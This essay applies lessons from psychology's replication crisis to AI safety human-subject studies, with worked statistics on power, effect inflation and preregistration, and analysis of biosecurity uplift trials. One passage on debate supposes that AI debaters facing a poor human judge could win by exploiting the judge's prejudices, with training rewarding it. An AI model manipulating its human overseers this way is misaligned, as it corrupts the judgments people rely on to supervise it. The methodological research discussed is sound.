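# What psychology's replication crisis teaches human-subject studies in AI safety

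## The replication crisis and the AI safety studies it bears on

The replication crisis is the discovery, made mostly during the 2010s by psychologists and researchers in neighbouring fields, that many published findings do not reappear when someone repeats the study with new data. Repeating a study this way is called replication, while re-running the original analysis on the original data is a more modest check called reproduction. Methodologists had complained about the habits behind the problem since around 1960, with little effect. In the early 2010s, the social psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that seemed to show extrasensory perception. Other researchers repeated them and found no such effect, which troubled many psychologists because Bem had used much the same procedures and statistics as everyone else. Several groups set out to measure how common the problem was.

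Psychology's replication problems matter to AI safety researchers because much of their evidence also comes from people. Paid workers choose the better of two chatbot answers, biologists grade a model's advice on dangerous experiments, and novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without AI help. In these human-subject studies, researchers use people's judgments or performance to draw conclusions about an AI system. The subject matter is far from Bem's, but the method is mostly the same. Researchers recruit people, give them some items, compare averages, and test for significance, and many of the same things can go wrong. Both *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cite psychology's replication record as a warning to AI researchers.

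### P-values, effect sizes and power

Suppose 20 people each read two answers to a question, one from model A and one from model B, and 15 of them prefer A's. People in general may prefer A's answer, or the split may be due to chance. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. Here "no effect" means that each person is equally likely to choose either answer, like a coin toss. Twenty coin tosses give a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, about 4% of the time, so p is about 0.04. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this one is significant. If one of the 15 had preferred B's answer instead, the split would have been 14 to 6, p would have been about 0.12, and the result would not have been significant.

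Effect size is how large the difference is, which is separate from the p-value. In the example it is 25 percentage points, the difference between 75% and the 50% expected from a coin toss. If 510,000 people out of a million preferred A, the p-value would be tiny, but the effect would be only one percentage point. Psychologists often express effect sizes as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one perfectly predicts the other. In an experiment that compares two equally sized groups whose scores follow bell curves, an r of 0.25 means that a random member of the better group outscores a random member of the other about 64% of the time. With an r of 0.10 the figure is about 56%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

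Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose 70% of all people prefer A. A study of 20 people reaches significance only if at least 15 of them choose A, which happens about 42% of the time, so its power is about 42%. When the study does reach significance, the preference it observes is at least 75% and averages about 80%, which is higher than the true 70%. A small study that finds a real effect therefore tends to exaggerate it. A second team that repeats the study with 20 new people will miss the effect more often than not, even though it is real.

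### Psychologists repeat their own studies

The first large measurement was *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015). Its 270 authors completed 100 replications of studies from the 2008 issues of three prominent psychology journals. Despite the word "reproducibility" in the title, these were replications, with new participants. Each team used the original materials where it could get them, asked the original authors to comment on its protocol, and publicly registered its plan before collecting data. Teams picked studies from a pool, so the sample was not strictly random, and expensive studies were less likely to be included.

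Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. The replications had an average power of 92% to detect effects as large as the original ones, so about 89 of the 97 should have come out significant if every original effect was real and accurately measured. Only 35 of them (36%) did. The average effect size fell by half, from an r of 0.40 to 0.20.

That calculation assumes the original effects were accurately measured. If they were inflated, as in the 20-person example, then the replications had less power than their planners thought, and some of the missing successes are real effects that the original studies overstated. The project could not separate these from effects that never existed. Still, near misses probably do not explain all the failures. If most of the failures had been real effects that fell just short of significance, their p-values would cluster not far above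 0.05. Instead, they spread almost evenly across the range, roughly as p-values do when there is no effect.

In cognitive psychology, 50% of results replicated, compared with 25% in social psychology, partly because cognitive psychology's effects were larger and its designs often measured the same person many times. Results with stronger original evidence also replicated more often. Of the 32 with an original p-value below 0.001, 20 replicated, compared with 2 of the 11 with a p-value above 0.04. The experience and expertise of the original and replication teams made little visible difference.

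SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a much larger programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, published its replication results in *Nature* in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect. By the usual test (a significant result with the same pattern as the original), 49% of papers and 55% of individual claims replicated. Psychology was near the middle of the six fields, with 49% of its 58 papers replicating. For about 10% of all papers, the replication found a significant result in the opposite direction.

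The median effect size fell from an r of 0.25 to 0.10. In the two-group comparison above, that drop means the better group wins 56% of random match-ups instead of 64%.

The two projects sampled different journals and used replications of different strength, so the rise from 36% to 49% does not show that psychology improved. SCORE also found no significant trend by year of publication. It provides little evidence about recent reforms, however. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) notes that journals have tightened their rules since 2018 and that newer papers might do better.

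"About half" is also an average, and replication rates vary widely across psychology. Nosek, Hardwicke and colleagues (2022), in *Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological Science*, pooled 307 replications and found that 64% succeeded, with effects 68% as large as the originals. One project in that pool retested 101 associations between personality traits and life outcomes, and 90% of them replicated. Published results in some parts of psychology are therefore quite dependable, and using human subjects does not by itself give an AI safety study a 50% chance of failing to replicate.

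### What a failed replication can and cannot show

How many findings replicated depends on what counts as replicating. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria to the SCORE results and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling each original study with its replication and testing whether the combined data showed an effect, which is a generous test because the original result counts toward the outcome. Criteria that require the two effect sizes to match tended to give the lowest rates, partly because they also count a replication as a failure when its effect is much larger than the original. The median across all thirteen was 49.3%, the same as the rate from the plain significance test. Which criterion is right depends on the use. An effect that shrinks by half is acceptable to someone who needs to know only whether it exists, but not to someone who has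 set a safety threshold at a particular effect size.

Some shrinkage was also to be expected because the project repeated only positive results. Results selected for being high will on average come out lower the second time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. This can happen without any misconduct, and it is why the 20-person study overstates its effect when it succeeds. SCORE's own selection was fairly mild. In a subsample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues extracted all the claims, significant or not, and estimated that about 90% were significant anyway. Most of the filtering must have happened before the papers were published.

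A single failed replication does not show that the original finding was false. The replication may have missed a real effect by chance, its participants or setting may have differed in some way that matters, or the second team may have made a mistake. The Open Science Collaboration wrote that it had not established any of the effects it studied as true or false. A successful replication can also mislead, because if both studies use the same faulty measure, the result can replicate without meaning what the researchers think it means.

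These are good reasons to suspend judgment about any one finding, but they explain the whole pattern much less well. Critics of the 2015 project argued that its teams had departed from the original procedures or had used too few participants. Nosek and colleagues describe a direct test in which another group reran ten of the disputed replications with a median of 1,279 participants, using the same protocols in one condition and expert-revised protocols in the other. The revisions produced little or no increase in effect sizes. Projects that ran one protocol at many sites found only modest variation between sites, usually too little to make an effect appear or vanish.

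What did cause the failures, then? Researchers usually name several things at once:

- Small samples give low power, so real effects go missing and the ones that reach significance look too big.
- Flexible analysis lets a researcher try several outcomes, exclusions or statistical models and report whichever worked, and simulations have shown that this can push the false-positive rate far above the nominal 5%.
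- Selective publication keeps the studies that found nothing out of sight.
- Narrow samples of people and items (one university's students, one set of stories) can yield results that hold for those people and those items and for few others.
- Weak measures bury an effect in noise, or capture something other than what the study's claim is about.

The case for the first three rests largely on arithmetic. Nosek and colleagues cite reviews that often put the median power of published psychology studies below 50%. With power that low, fewer than half of published results should be significant, even if every hypothesis were correct. The actual share is 90% or more. Either negative results are going unpublished or researchers are adjusting their analyses until weak results become significant, and probably both. The case for narrow samples is less settled. The multi-site projects suggest that changing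 the participants seldom determines whether an effect replicates, but those projects used the same protocol and items at every site, so they cannot rule out problems caused by a narrow choice of items.

### The studies that AI safety runs on people

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) made the case for experiments of this sort before most of today's studies existed. It starts from the premise that human values are too complicated to write down as rules. Developers therefore ask people many questions about which action or answer is better, and train the AI system on the replies. If people answered such questions reliably, the only remaining uncertainty would be about machine learning. But people have biases, lack specialist knowledge and can only think for so long. How well the trained system matches human values then depends on how good its human judges are, and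 someone has to test the judges to find that out, because machine-learning research will not reveal it.

Irving and Askell worked through the example of debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human decides who won. A good judge with two good debaters could reach correct answers that the judge would never have found alone. With a poor judge, debaters might win by exploiting the judge's prejudices, and training would then reward them for it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps if judges are above some threshold of ability and does harm if they are below it, but they did not know on which side ordinary people fall. The two proposed running the experiment with human debaters because language models in 2019 could not hold a serious debate.

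Irving and Askell's own informal trials show how hard such results are to interpret. In one game, two debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won. Irving and Askell gave this result little weight because a judge could expose the liar by asking both players to list details quickly, which might not work on an AI. In another trial, on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar.

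They also wanted enough questions, judges and debaters to reach statistical significance, but warned that this would be hard because researchers would want to test many variations of the procedure. Psychology's replication crisis arose under the same conditions of scarce participants and many hypotheses.

AI safety researchers now run roughly five kinds of human-subject studies. In preference labelling, the kind closest to Irving and Askell's starting point, people choose the best of two or more AI answers. Developers use these choices to decide which behaviour to reward in training, or which of two models they prefer. In expert rating, specialists score a model's outputs, for instance on how much its advice would help someone grow a pathogen. The scores help a developer decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

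Both kinds rest on people's scores, so it matters whether a different person would have given the same ones. Inter-rater reliability is how far different raters give the same items consistent scores. If two experts each grade ten answers for danger, and the answers that alarm one also alarm the other, reliability is high; if knowing one expert's grades tells you nothing about the other's, it is close to zero. A common way to put a number on this is the intraclass correlation, or ICC: the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items, as opposed to the raters or random noise. Suppose one expert gives three answers the scores 1, 2 and 3, and a stricter colleague gives the same answers 3, 4 and 5. They agree perfectly about the order. But only a third of the variation comes from the answers and the rest comes from who was grading, so the ICC is 0.33. (Some versions of the ICC ignore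 constant differences in strictness and would give these two a perfect 1, so it is worth checking which one a study reports.)

Red-teaming means having people try to make a model behave harmfully, so that the developer can see which safeguards to repair before release. An interpretability user study tests whether an explanation of a model helps people predict, correct or audit it, which helps auditors decide whether to rely on that kind of explanation. An uplift trial is a randomised experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI access. Its results inform decisions about whether to release a model, and with what restrictions, because the concern about a dangerous capability is often how much it would help an attacker.

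Uplift trials look the most like psychology experiments. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 such studies, nearly half of which dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, compared with a median of 206 for the original studies in SCORE's effect-size analysis. Most of the uplift studies used convenience samples, recruited through partner organisations, social media or direct outreach. Three of the 16 teams did not expect to publish at all, for proprietary or security reasons. Those reasons differ from the ones behind psychology's file-drawer problem, but outsiders would likewise not see the results.

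Trials that concern weapons can be far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. One laboratory study by the AI developer Anthropic had 8 participants and reported no evidence of uplift. A pilot trial had 10 participants, five per group, and showed a trend in favour of AI. An OpenAI study had 100 participants and found at most mild uplift, which was not significant.

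Some of these studies are very small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that this does not matter, or at least that statistical power is the wrong goal. Based on a trial of its protocol with volunteers, it concludes that an uplift study should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, and that formal hypothesis tests make little sense because nobody currently uses these studies for a single go or no-go decision.

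The first half of that seems right. Watching eight novices at a bench can reveal where they get stuck and how the AI responds, and a p-value would add little. The second half is harder to accept. Paskov and colleagues report that uplift studies increasingly inform deployment decisions, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says such trials feed directly into deployment decisions and safety thresholds. Even if a trial is never the only input, "no evidence of uplift" is a conclusion about whether an effect exists, and readers will take it as one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, says a report should be clear about what its experiment did and did not have the statistical power to show, especially when the sample is small. Both camps could probably accept this more modest requirement.

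In psychology, null results usually went unpublished, but in an uplift trial for misuse a null result is reassuring, so low statistical power can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a trial has five people in each group, and four of the five with AI complete a dangerous task while only one of the five without it does. Fisher's exact test, the standard test for such small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.21, so the researchers would report no significant difference.

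## Statistical power: how many participants an uplift trial needs

A trial with five people in each group would usually miss even a very large effect. Suppose AI access raises novices' success rate from 20% to 80%. Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the successes split 5 to 0, 5 to 1 or 4 to 0, which happens about 38% of the time.

Researchers can avoid this by working out beforehand how many people they need. For a trial that compares two success rates, the usual formula is:

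n per arm = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

An arm is one of the groups, n is the number of people in it, and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates the researchers expect without and with AI.

The standard error is the typical size of the gap between the observed difference between two groups and the true difference. It equals the square root of the bracketed term divided by n, so it shrinks as the groups grow. Inside the brackets, p(1 − p) is the variance of one person's pass-or-fail result. It is 0.25 when half of people succeed and close to zero when nearly everyone succeeds or nearly everyone fails.

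The term z_α is the number of standard errors the observed difference must reach to count as significant. At the 5% level, it is 1.96 for a two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction, and 1.645 for a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. If the true difference equaled this threshold, the observed difference would fall below it half the time, so power would be only 50%. The term z_β is the extra distance, in standard errors, needed to raise power above 50%. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. Setting the expected difference equal to z_α + z_β standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

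Because the formula squares the difference, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people. The baseline matters too. With a one-sided 5% test and 90% power, a rise from 30% to 60% takes about 43 people per arm to detect, while a rise from 3% to 6% takes about 810, though both are doublings. (The formula is an approximation, and exact tests like Fisher's usually need somewhat more people.)

### Exaggerated effects and wrong signs

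Small studies that find a real effect tend to exaggerate it, as in the earlier example of 20 people choosing between two models. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a type M (magnitude) error and measure it by dividing the average significant estimate by the true effect. They also describe a type S (sign) error, a significant result in the wrong direction, such as a finding that AI hinders novices when it actually helps them.

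Both come from looking only at significant results. If the true effect is one standard error and the line for significance is about two, then no estimate can be significant without being about twice too large. Occasionally chance pushes an estimate so far the other way that it crosses the opposite line. For a two-sided 5% test and estimates that follow a bell curve, the numbers are as follows:

| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Average exaggeration of significant results | Significant results with the wrong sign |
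|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 times | almost none |
| 2 | about 50% | 1.4 times | almost none |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 0.65 | 10% | 3.7 times | 5% |

As power falls, exaggeration becomes a problem well before wrong signs do. Even a sample of thousands can be too small if the true effect is small enough, as in Gelman and Carlin's main example, a survey of 2,972 people. In that survey, 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Research on sex ratios rarely finds differences much above one percentage point. Even if the true difference were one point, a significant result from a survey of this size would overstate it about eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

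The assumed true effect has to come from outside the study, because a study's own significant estimate is probably inflated. Pilots have the same problem, so a team that bases its main trial's sample size on an exciting result from a ten-person pilot will probably recruit too few participants.

Statisticians disagree about how useful the concepts of Type S and Type M errors are. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, wrote that he would not typically use these tools because he does not want to summarise data by statistical significance at all. This surprised Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, since the original article recommends them quite forcefully. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that researchers would do better to report the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that could have reached significance,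 and to test against a minimum effect instead of zero. Nobody in this dispute denies that significant results from small studies tend to be inflated.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest uplift trial in a physical biology laboratory so far. The nonprofit Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model how someone might build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk substitutes. The team randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet only, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. Nobody taught the participants any laboratory technique. The primary outcome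 was whether a person completed all three core tasks.

The planners assumed that 18.8% of people would do so without AI and 40.4% with it. For a one-sided 5% test with 90% power, they calculated that they needed about 75 people per arm. (The formula above gives about 72.)

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that 5 of the 76 people without AI completed the core tasks (6.6%), as did 4 of the 77 with AI (5.2%; p = 0.759). It acknowledges that with nine successes in the whole trial, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

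The planners had built their baseline from separate guesses of how many participants would succeed at each of the three core tasks without AI. They assumed 53% for the first, growing cells, and 55% succeeded. For the other two they assumed 58.5% and 42%, but the actual rates were 18% and 12%. Errors like these compound when success means passing every task. If each of three independent guesses is a quarter too high, the estimated chance of passing all three is almost double the true one.

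The trial would have needed roughly 350 people per arm to detect a doubling from the actual baseline of 6.6%. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that it had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. Odds are successes divided by failures, so from a 6.6% baseline these ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17%. The calculation combined the observed baseline with hypothetical effects. It therefore avoids the circularity that statisticians often object to in power calculations made after the fact, where researchers tend to plug in the effect they have just observed.

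With five successes in the arm without AI, the AI arm would have needed 13 to reach significance, so the critical effect size was a completion rate 2.6 times as high. If AI had truly doubled the rate, any significant result alongside those five successes would have overstated the effect.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' medians were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters' were the closest, at 8% and 16%. The groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that superforecasters are better than specialists at forecasting.

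The formula gives about 115 people per arm using the overall median forecast and about 280 using the superforecasters' median. Active Site approached the survey team only in August 2025, the last month of the trial, so the forecasts came too late to change the plan. Asking a few dozen outsiders to guess the baseline takes little effort compared with running an eight-week trial, and doing it before this trial would have shown that the planners were too optimistic.

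### Getting more out of nine successes

Hong and colleagues tried to learn more from the trial by pooling all five tasks. After the trial, they fitted several Bayesian models and chose the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting. This model treats AI's effects on the five tasks as related and allows for differences in skill between participants. Under this model, AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, and there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62.

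The statistical model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although the raw ratio is 0.79. The estimate is higher because it also uses results from tasks where successes were more common, especially growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Using those results is reasonable if AI helps about equally with different laboratory tasks. There is some reason to doubt this, because in the chat logs the AI models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but made frequent errors on the second core task.

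The team also tracked partial progress by splitting four of the tasks into steps. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. (Active Site's summary has 16 of 17, but in both counts the only exception is the final step of one core task.) The steps are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses. Someone who never starts a task is missing from every later step, so a few extra starters in one arm can put it ahead at every step. Hong and colleagues also fitted a model to the furthest step each person reached, which deals with this problem. Depending on the task, it gave a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further.

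These results are decent evidence that mid-2025 models helped novices somewhat, particularly in the early stages, but much weaker evidence on whether the models helped anyone finish.

### What registration protected against

Before the participants began, the team publicly registered the trial, including its one-sided test, and fixed its primary outcome. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, significantly more of the AI arm succeeded at growing cells (80% compared with 62.5%, p = 0.025). Among all 153 participants, the same comparison gave p = 0.059, and neither p-value is corrected for the number of tests. Without a primary outcome on record, a team could have presented the cell result as its main finding and reported that AI gives novices a significant advantage in the laboratory.

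The team registered its detailed analysis plan after the trial had started but before unblinding, when the analysts learned who had been in which arm. The plan replaced the original test with Fisher's exact test, because so few people had succeeded that the original would have been unreliable. Analysts who know how many people succeeded overall, but not in which arm, can choose a test that suits the data without biasing the result. This depends on the blinding, which seems to have been careful. The assessors received coded samples from both arms mixed together, and the two coordinators who knew the assignments took no part in assessment or analysis. A late plan is still weaker than an early one in some ways, since its writers could quietly drop an outcome that hardly anyone achieved.

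The team also changed some thresholds. On the second day, it added an easier milestone to the warm-up task because few people were passing. Before anyone had submitted a sample, it reduced the quantity that one core task required. After the trial but before unblinding, it cut the success threshold for another core task to a fifth of the original, which participants had received too little material to reach. Lowering a threshold for both arms while blind does not favour either arm, but the 12% and 18% who passed that last task might not have met the original standard.

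Registration did not protect the pooled model, because the team devised it after the trial, and Hong and colleagues describe the step-by-step results as exploratory. Registration could not improve the trial's power either. The planned sample size was based on a baseline almost three times too high.

### Ruling out a dangerous effect

A non-significant result can mean that AI makes no difference, or that the trial was too small to detect one. A reader who takes it to mean "no risk" is assuming the first explanation.

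A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true effect in 95% of trials. Hong and colleagues report a difference of −1.4 percentage points in the rate of completing the core tasks with AI compared with without it, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate, but not with AI raising it by ten percentage points.

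Whether that is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. Statisticians call the smallest effect that would change a decision the smallest effect of interest. Once a developer has chosen one, it can turn the usual test around: assume that the uplift is at least that large, rather than zero, and ask whether the data contradict this. An equivalence test does so in both directions, to show that two groups are practically the same. For a safety decision only the upper side matters, and the rule is simple. If the top of the interval is below the threshold, the trial has ruled out a dangerous effect. (A one-sided 5% test uses the top of a 90% interval, so using a 95% interval is slightly stricter.)

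The Active Site trial rules out an uplift of ten percentage points, but not an uplift of five points or a doubling of the success rate. The result was a little lucky, because the AI arm happened to do slightly worse than the control arm, which lowered the whole interval for the uplift. If the true success rate were 6.6% in both arms, a trial would need about 106 people per arm for a 90% chance of ruling out a ten-point uplift, and about 420 per arm for a five-point uplift.

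The main advantage of this approach is that a null result from a small trial no longer looks reassuring. Suppose one person succeeds in each group of five. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −45 to +45 percentage points, so the trial has ruled out almost nothing. This approach puts the burden of proof on whoever says the model is safe, and they can meet it by running a bigger trial.

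A developer can test for danger in the same way, by checking whether the bottom of the interval is above the threshold. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends this kind of test against a minimum effect. If the interval includes the threshold, the result is inconclusive.

Choosing the threshold is the hard part. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much novice uplift is meaningful. One option is to estimate how much a given uplift would raise the risk of serious harm. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if a future trial were to find that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. These are guesses about a hypothetical, but they express uplift as a change in risk that a policymaker could weigh.

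The trial was more informative than its p-value suggests, because the interval excludes the 15-point uplift that the median forecaster had expected. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Lowering it somewhat was reasonable, at least for the models and novices in the trial.

### Written tests and system cards

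Trials of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, in which novices answered difficult biology questions and solved coding problems with or without AI. It reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The effect is large on either measure, and the interval is well above 1, the value that would indicate no effect.

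The trial could do this with only 57 participants because most of the questions went to ten people without science degrees, who worked through about 200 written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and not having it. Each of them therefore contributed dozens of results and served as their own comparison, so differences in ability mostly cancelled out. The other 47 people had programming experience and typically did one coding task each, either with AI or without it. A design like this can show very clearly that AI helped these ten people with these questions, but it provides much less information about how much the benefit varies between novices, because the sample included only ten of them.

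Low power does not explain the gap between the two trials. The Active Site trial had roughly 90% power to detect an odds ratio of 4.16, which would have raised its core-task success rate from 6.6% to about 23%. The likelier explanation is that answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. Zhang and colleagues' one exception also suggests that AI's effect depends on the task. On a long virology problem, participants in both arms received the key scientific paper at the start, and those with AI scored no better than those without (0.53 compared with 0.58). AI may help most when the difficulty is finding the right information.

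AI developers also report their own trials in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model before release. These trials tend to be small. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one from Anthropic with 8 to 10 people per group, who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. A graded score carries more information than a pass or fail, so the trial had more statistical power than its headcount suggests. If the outcome were pass or fail, and one of ten people succeeded without AI, at least seven of ten would have to succeed with AI for Fisher's test to give a significant result.

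Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two uplift trials, one of which asked people to write virology protocols. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the card, reports that participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful than its predecessor, but small groups often produce reversals like this by chance, and averages without confidence intervals aren't enough to tell which happened here.

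### Description or power

If adequate power takes hundreds of people, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* may be right that uplift studies should aim for description rather than formal tests. In its ten-person pilot, run by a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory, four of the five people with AI had finished the procedure after two attempts, compared with three of the five without it, a difference of one person. The paper argues that people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation for formal tests, and that success is too hard to measure. It proposes recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage instead.

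In the pilot's early sessions, for example, the AI kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A single observation is enough to show that this kind of failure occurs. The failure also suggested a possible safeguard, having models refuse to give specific instructions for laboratory equipment.

Descriptive studies also need enough participants. The Los Alamos team proposes a rule of thumb based on the chance that a determined attacker would give up after a failed attempt. The number of people to recruit is one divided by that chance. If the chance is 1%, the AI group should have about 100 people, so that the study can detect a kind of success that happens 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one such success, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 people. The team acknowledges that larger studies are better,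 other things being equal, and would like a consortium to run some.

Wide variation between people seems to be a reason to recruit more participants, because it makes a small group more likely to be unrepresentative, which is as bad for a description as it is for a test. The standard remedy is random assignment and a large sample. Sample size also matters for release decisions. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that Anthropic's conclusion about that model's chemical and biological risks rested mostly on evaluations involving people. When these decisions depend so much on such studies, it matters how large an effect the studies could have missed.

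Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, makes a more practical case in an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided. The trial provides a baseline, which will make it easier to interpret a later finding of, say, a 15-percentage-point uplift. Righetti also thinks that cost is less of an obstacle than staff. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to building a leading biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 350 people per arm would come to about $8.7 million, though the real figure would be lower because many of the costs are fixed. AI companies also released four new frontier models while the trial was running, so a larger study's results will describe old models by the time they are reported.

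Better tasks could reduce the number of participants needed. The Los Alamos team advises choosing a procedure that almost nobody can complete without AI, to leave room for uplift to show. The Active Site trial shows the risk of this approach, which is that researchers learn very little if almost nobody can complete the procedure with AI either. Tasks of intermediate difficulty are more informative, but detecting the rise in success from 55% to 69% that Active Site saw on its cell-growing task would still take a little over 200 people per arm.

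The Los Alamos team also recommends splitting the procedure into independent segments and letting everyone attempt each one, even after failing the one before. At Active Site, people could not start the virus-production task until they had succeeded at growing cells, so nearly 40% of participants never tried it. With independent segments, every participant would add to the statistical power at every stage, and observers would see where novices go wrong in the later stages too.

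## Flexible analysis and preregistration

A trial that lets every participant attempt every segment has several outcomes instead of one, and testing each outcome adds another chance of a false positive. If AI has no effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one false positive. With 50 tests, the chance is about 92%.

Running many tests raises the chance that at least one will be significant by luck. Statisticians call this the multiplicity problem. It does a lot of harm when researchers run ten tests and report only the significant one. Reporting all ten avoids most of that harm, because readers can see that one significant result in ten is unimpressive.

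### How ordinary choices add up

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how much flexible analysis can raise the false-positive rate. They simulated experiments with 20 people per group and no true effect, analysed each of 15,000 samples in several ways, and counted how often at least one analysis gave a p-value below 0.05.

| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate |
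|---|---|
| Measure two related outcomes and report either one, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test is not significant, then test again | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, test whether the effect depends on gender, or do neither | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two of them, or all three | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

Each of these choices is easy to defend, but a researcher who allows themselves all four is more likely than not to find an effect that does not exist. Checking the data more often raises the false-positive rate above the figure in the second row. Someone who starts with 10 people per group, tests again after adding each new person per group, and stops at 50 per group will find a false effect 22% of the time.

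Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment, in which 20 students listened to one of two songs and then gave their dates of birth. Those who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger than those who heard the other song (p = 0.040), after adjusting for their fathers' ages. The team then disclosed that it had dropped a third group, checked the results after every ten or so participants, and asked many other questions that could have served as outcomes or adjustments. Without the adjustment, p was 0.33. In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall that everyone knew such practices were wrong but thought them about as wrong as jaywalking, and that their simulations persuaded them the practices were more like bank robbery.

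A researcher can have this problem even if she runs only one analysis. Suppose she looks at the data, sees that two raters gave strange scores, drops them, and runs a single test. If the scores had been different, she might have kept those raters and dropped others, so her p-value can't be interpreted as if she had fixed the rule beforehand. Gelman and the statistician Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

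Reasonable analysts can get different results from the same data even when none of them is seeking a particular result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a 2026 project by Aczel and colleagues in which independent researchers reanalysed the data behind published social science findings. About 74% of the reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its estimate.

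### The same choices in AI safety studies

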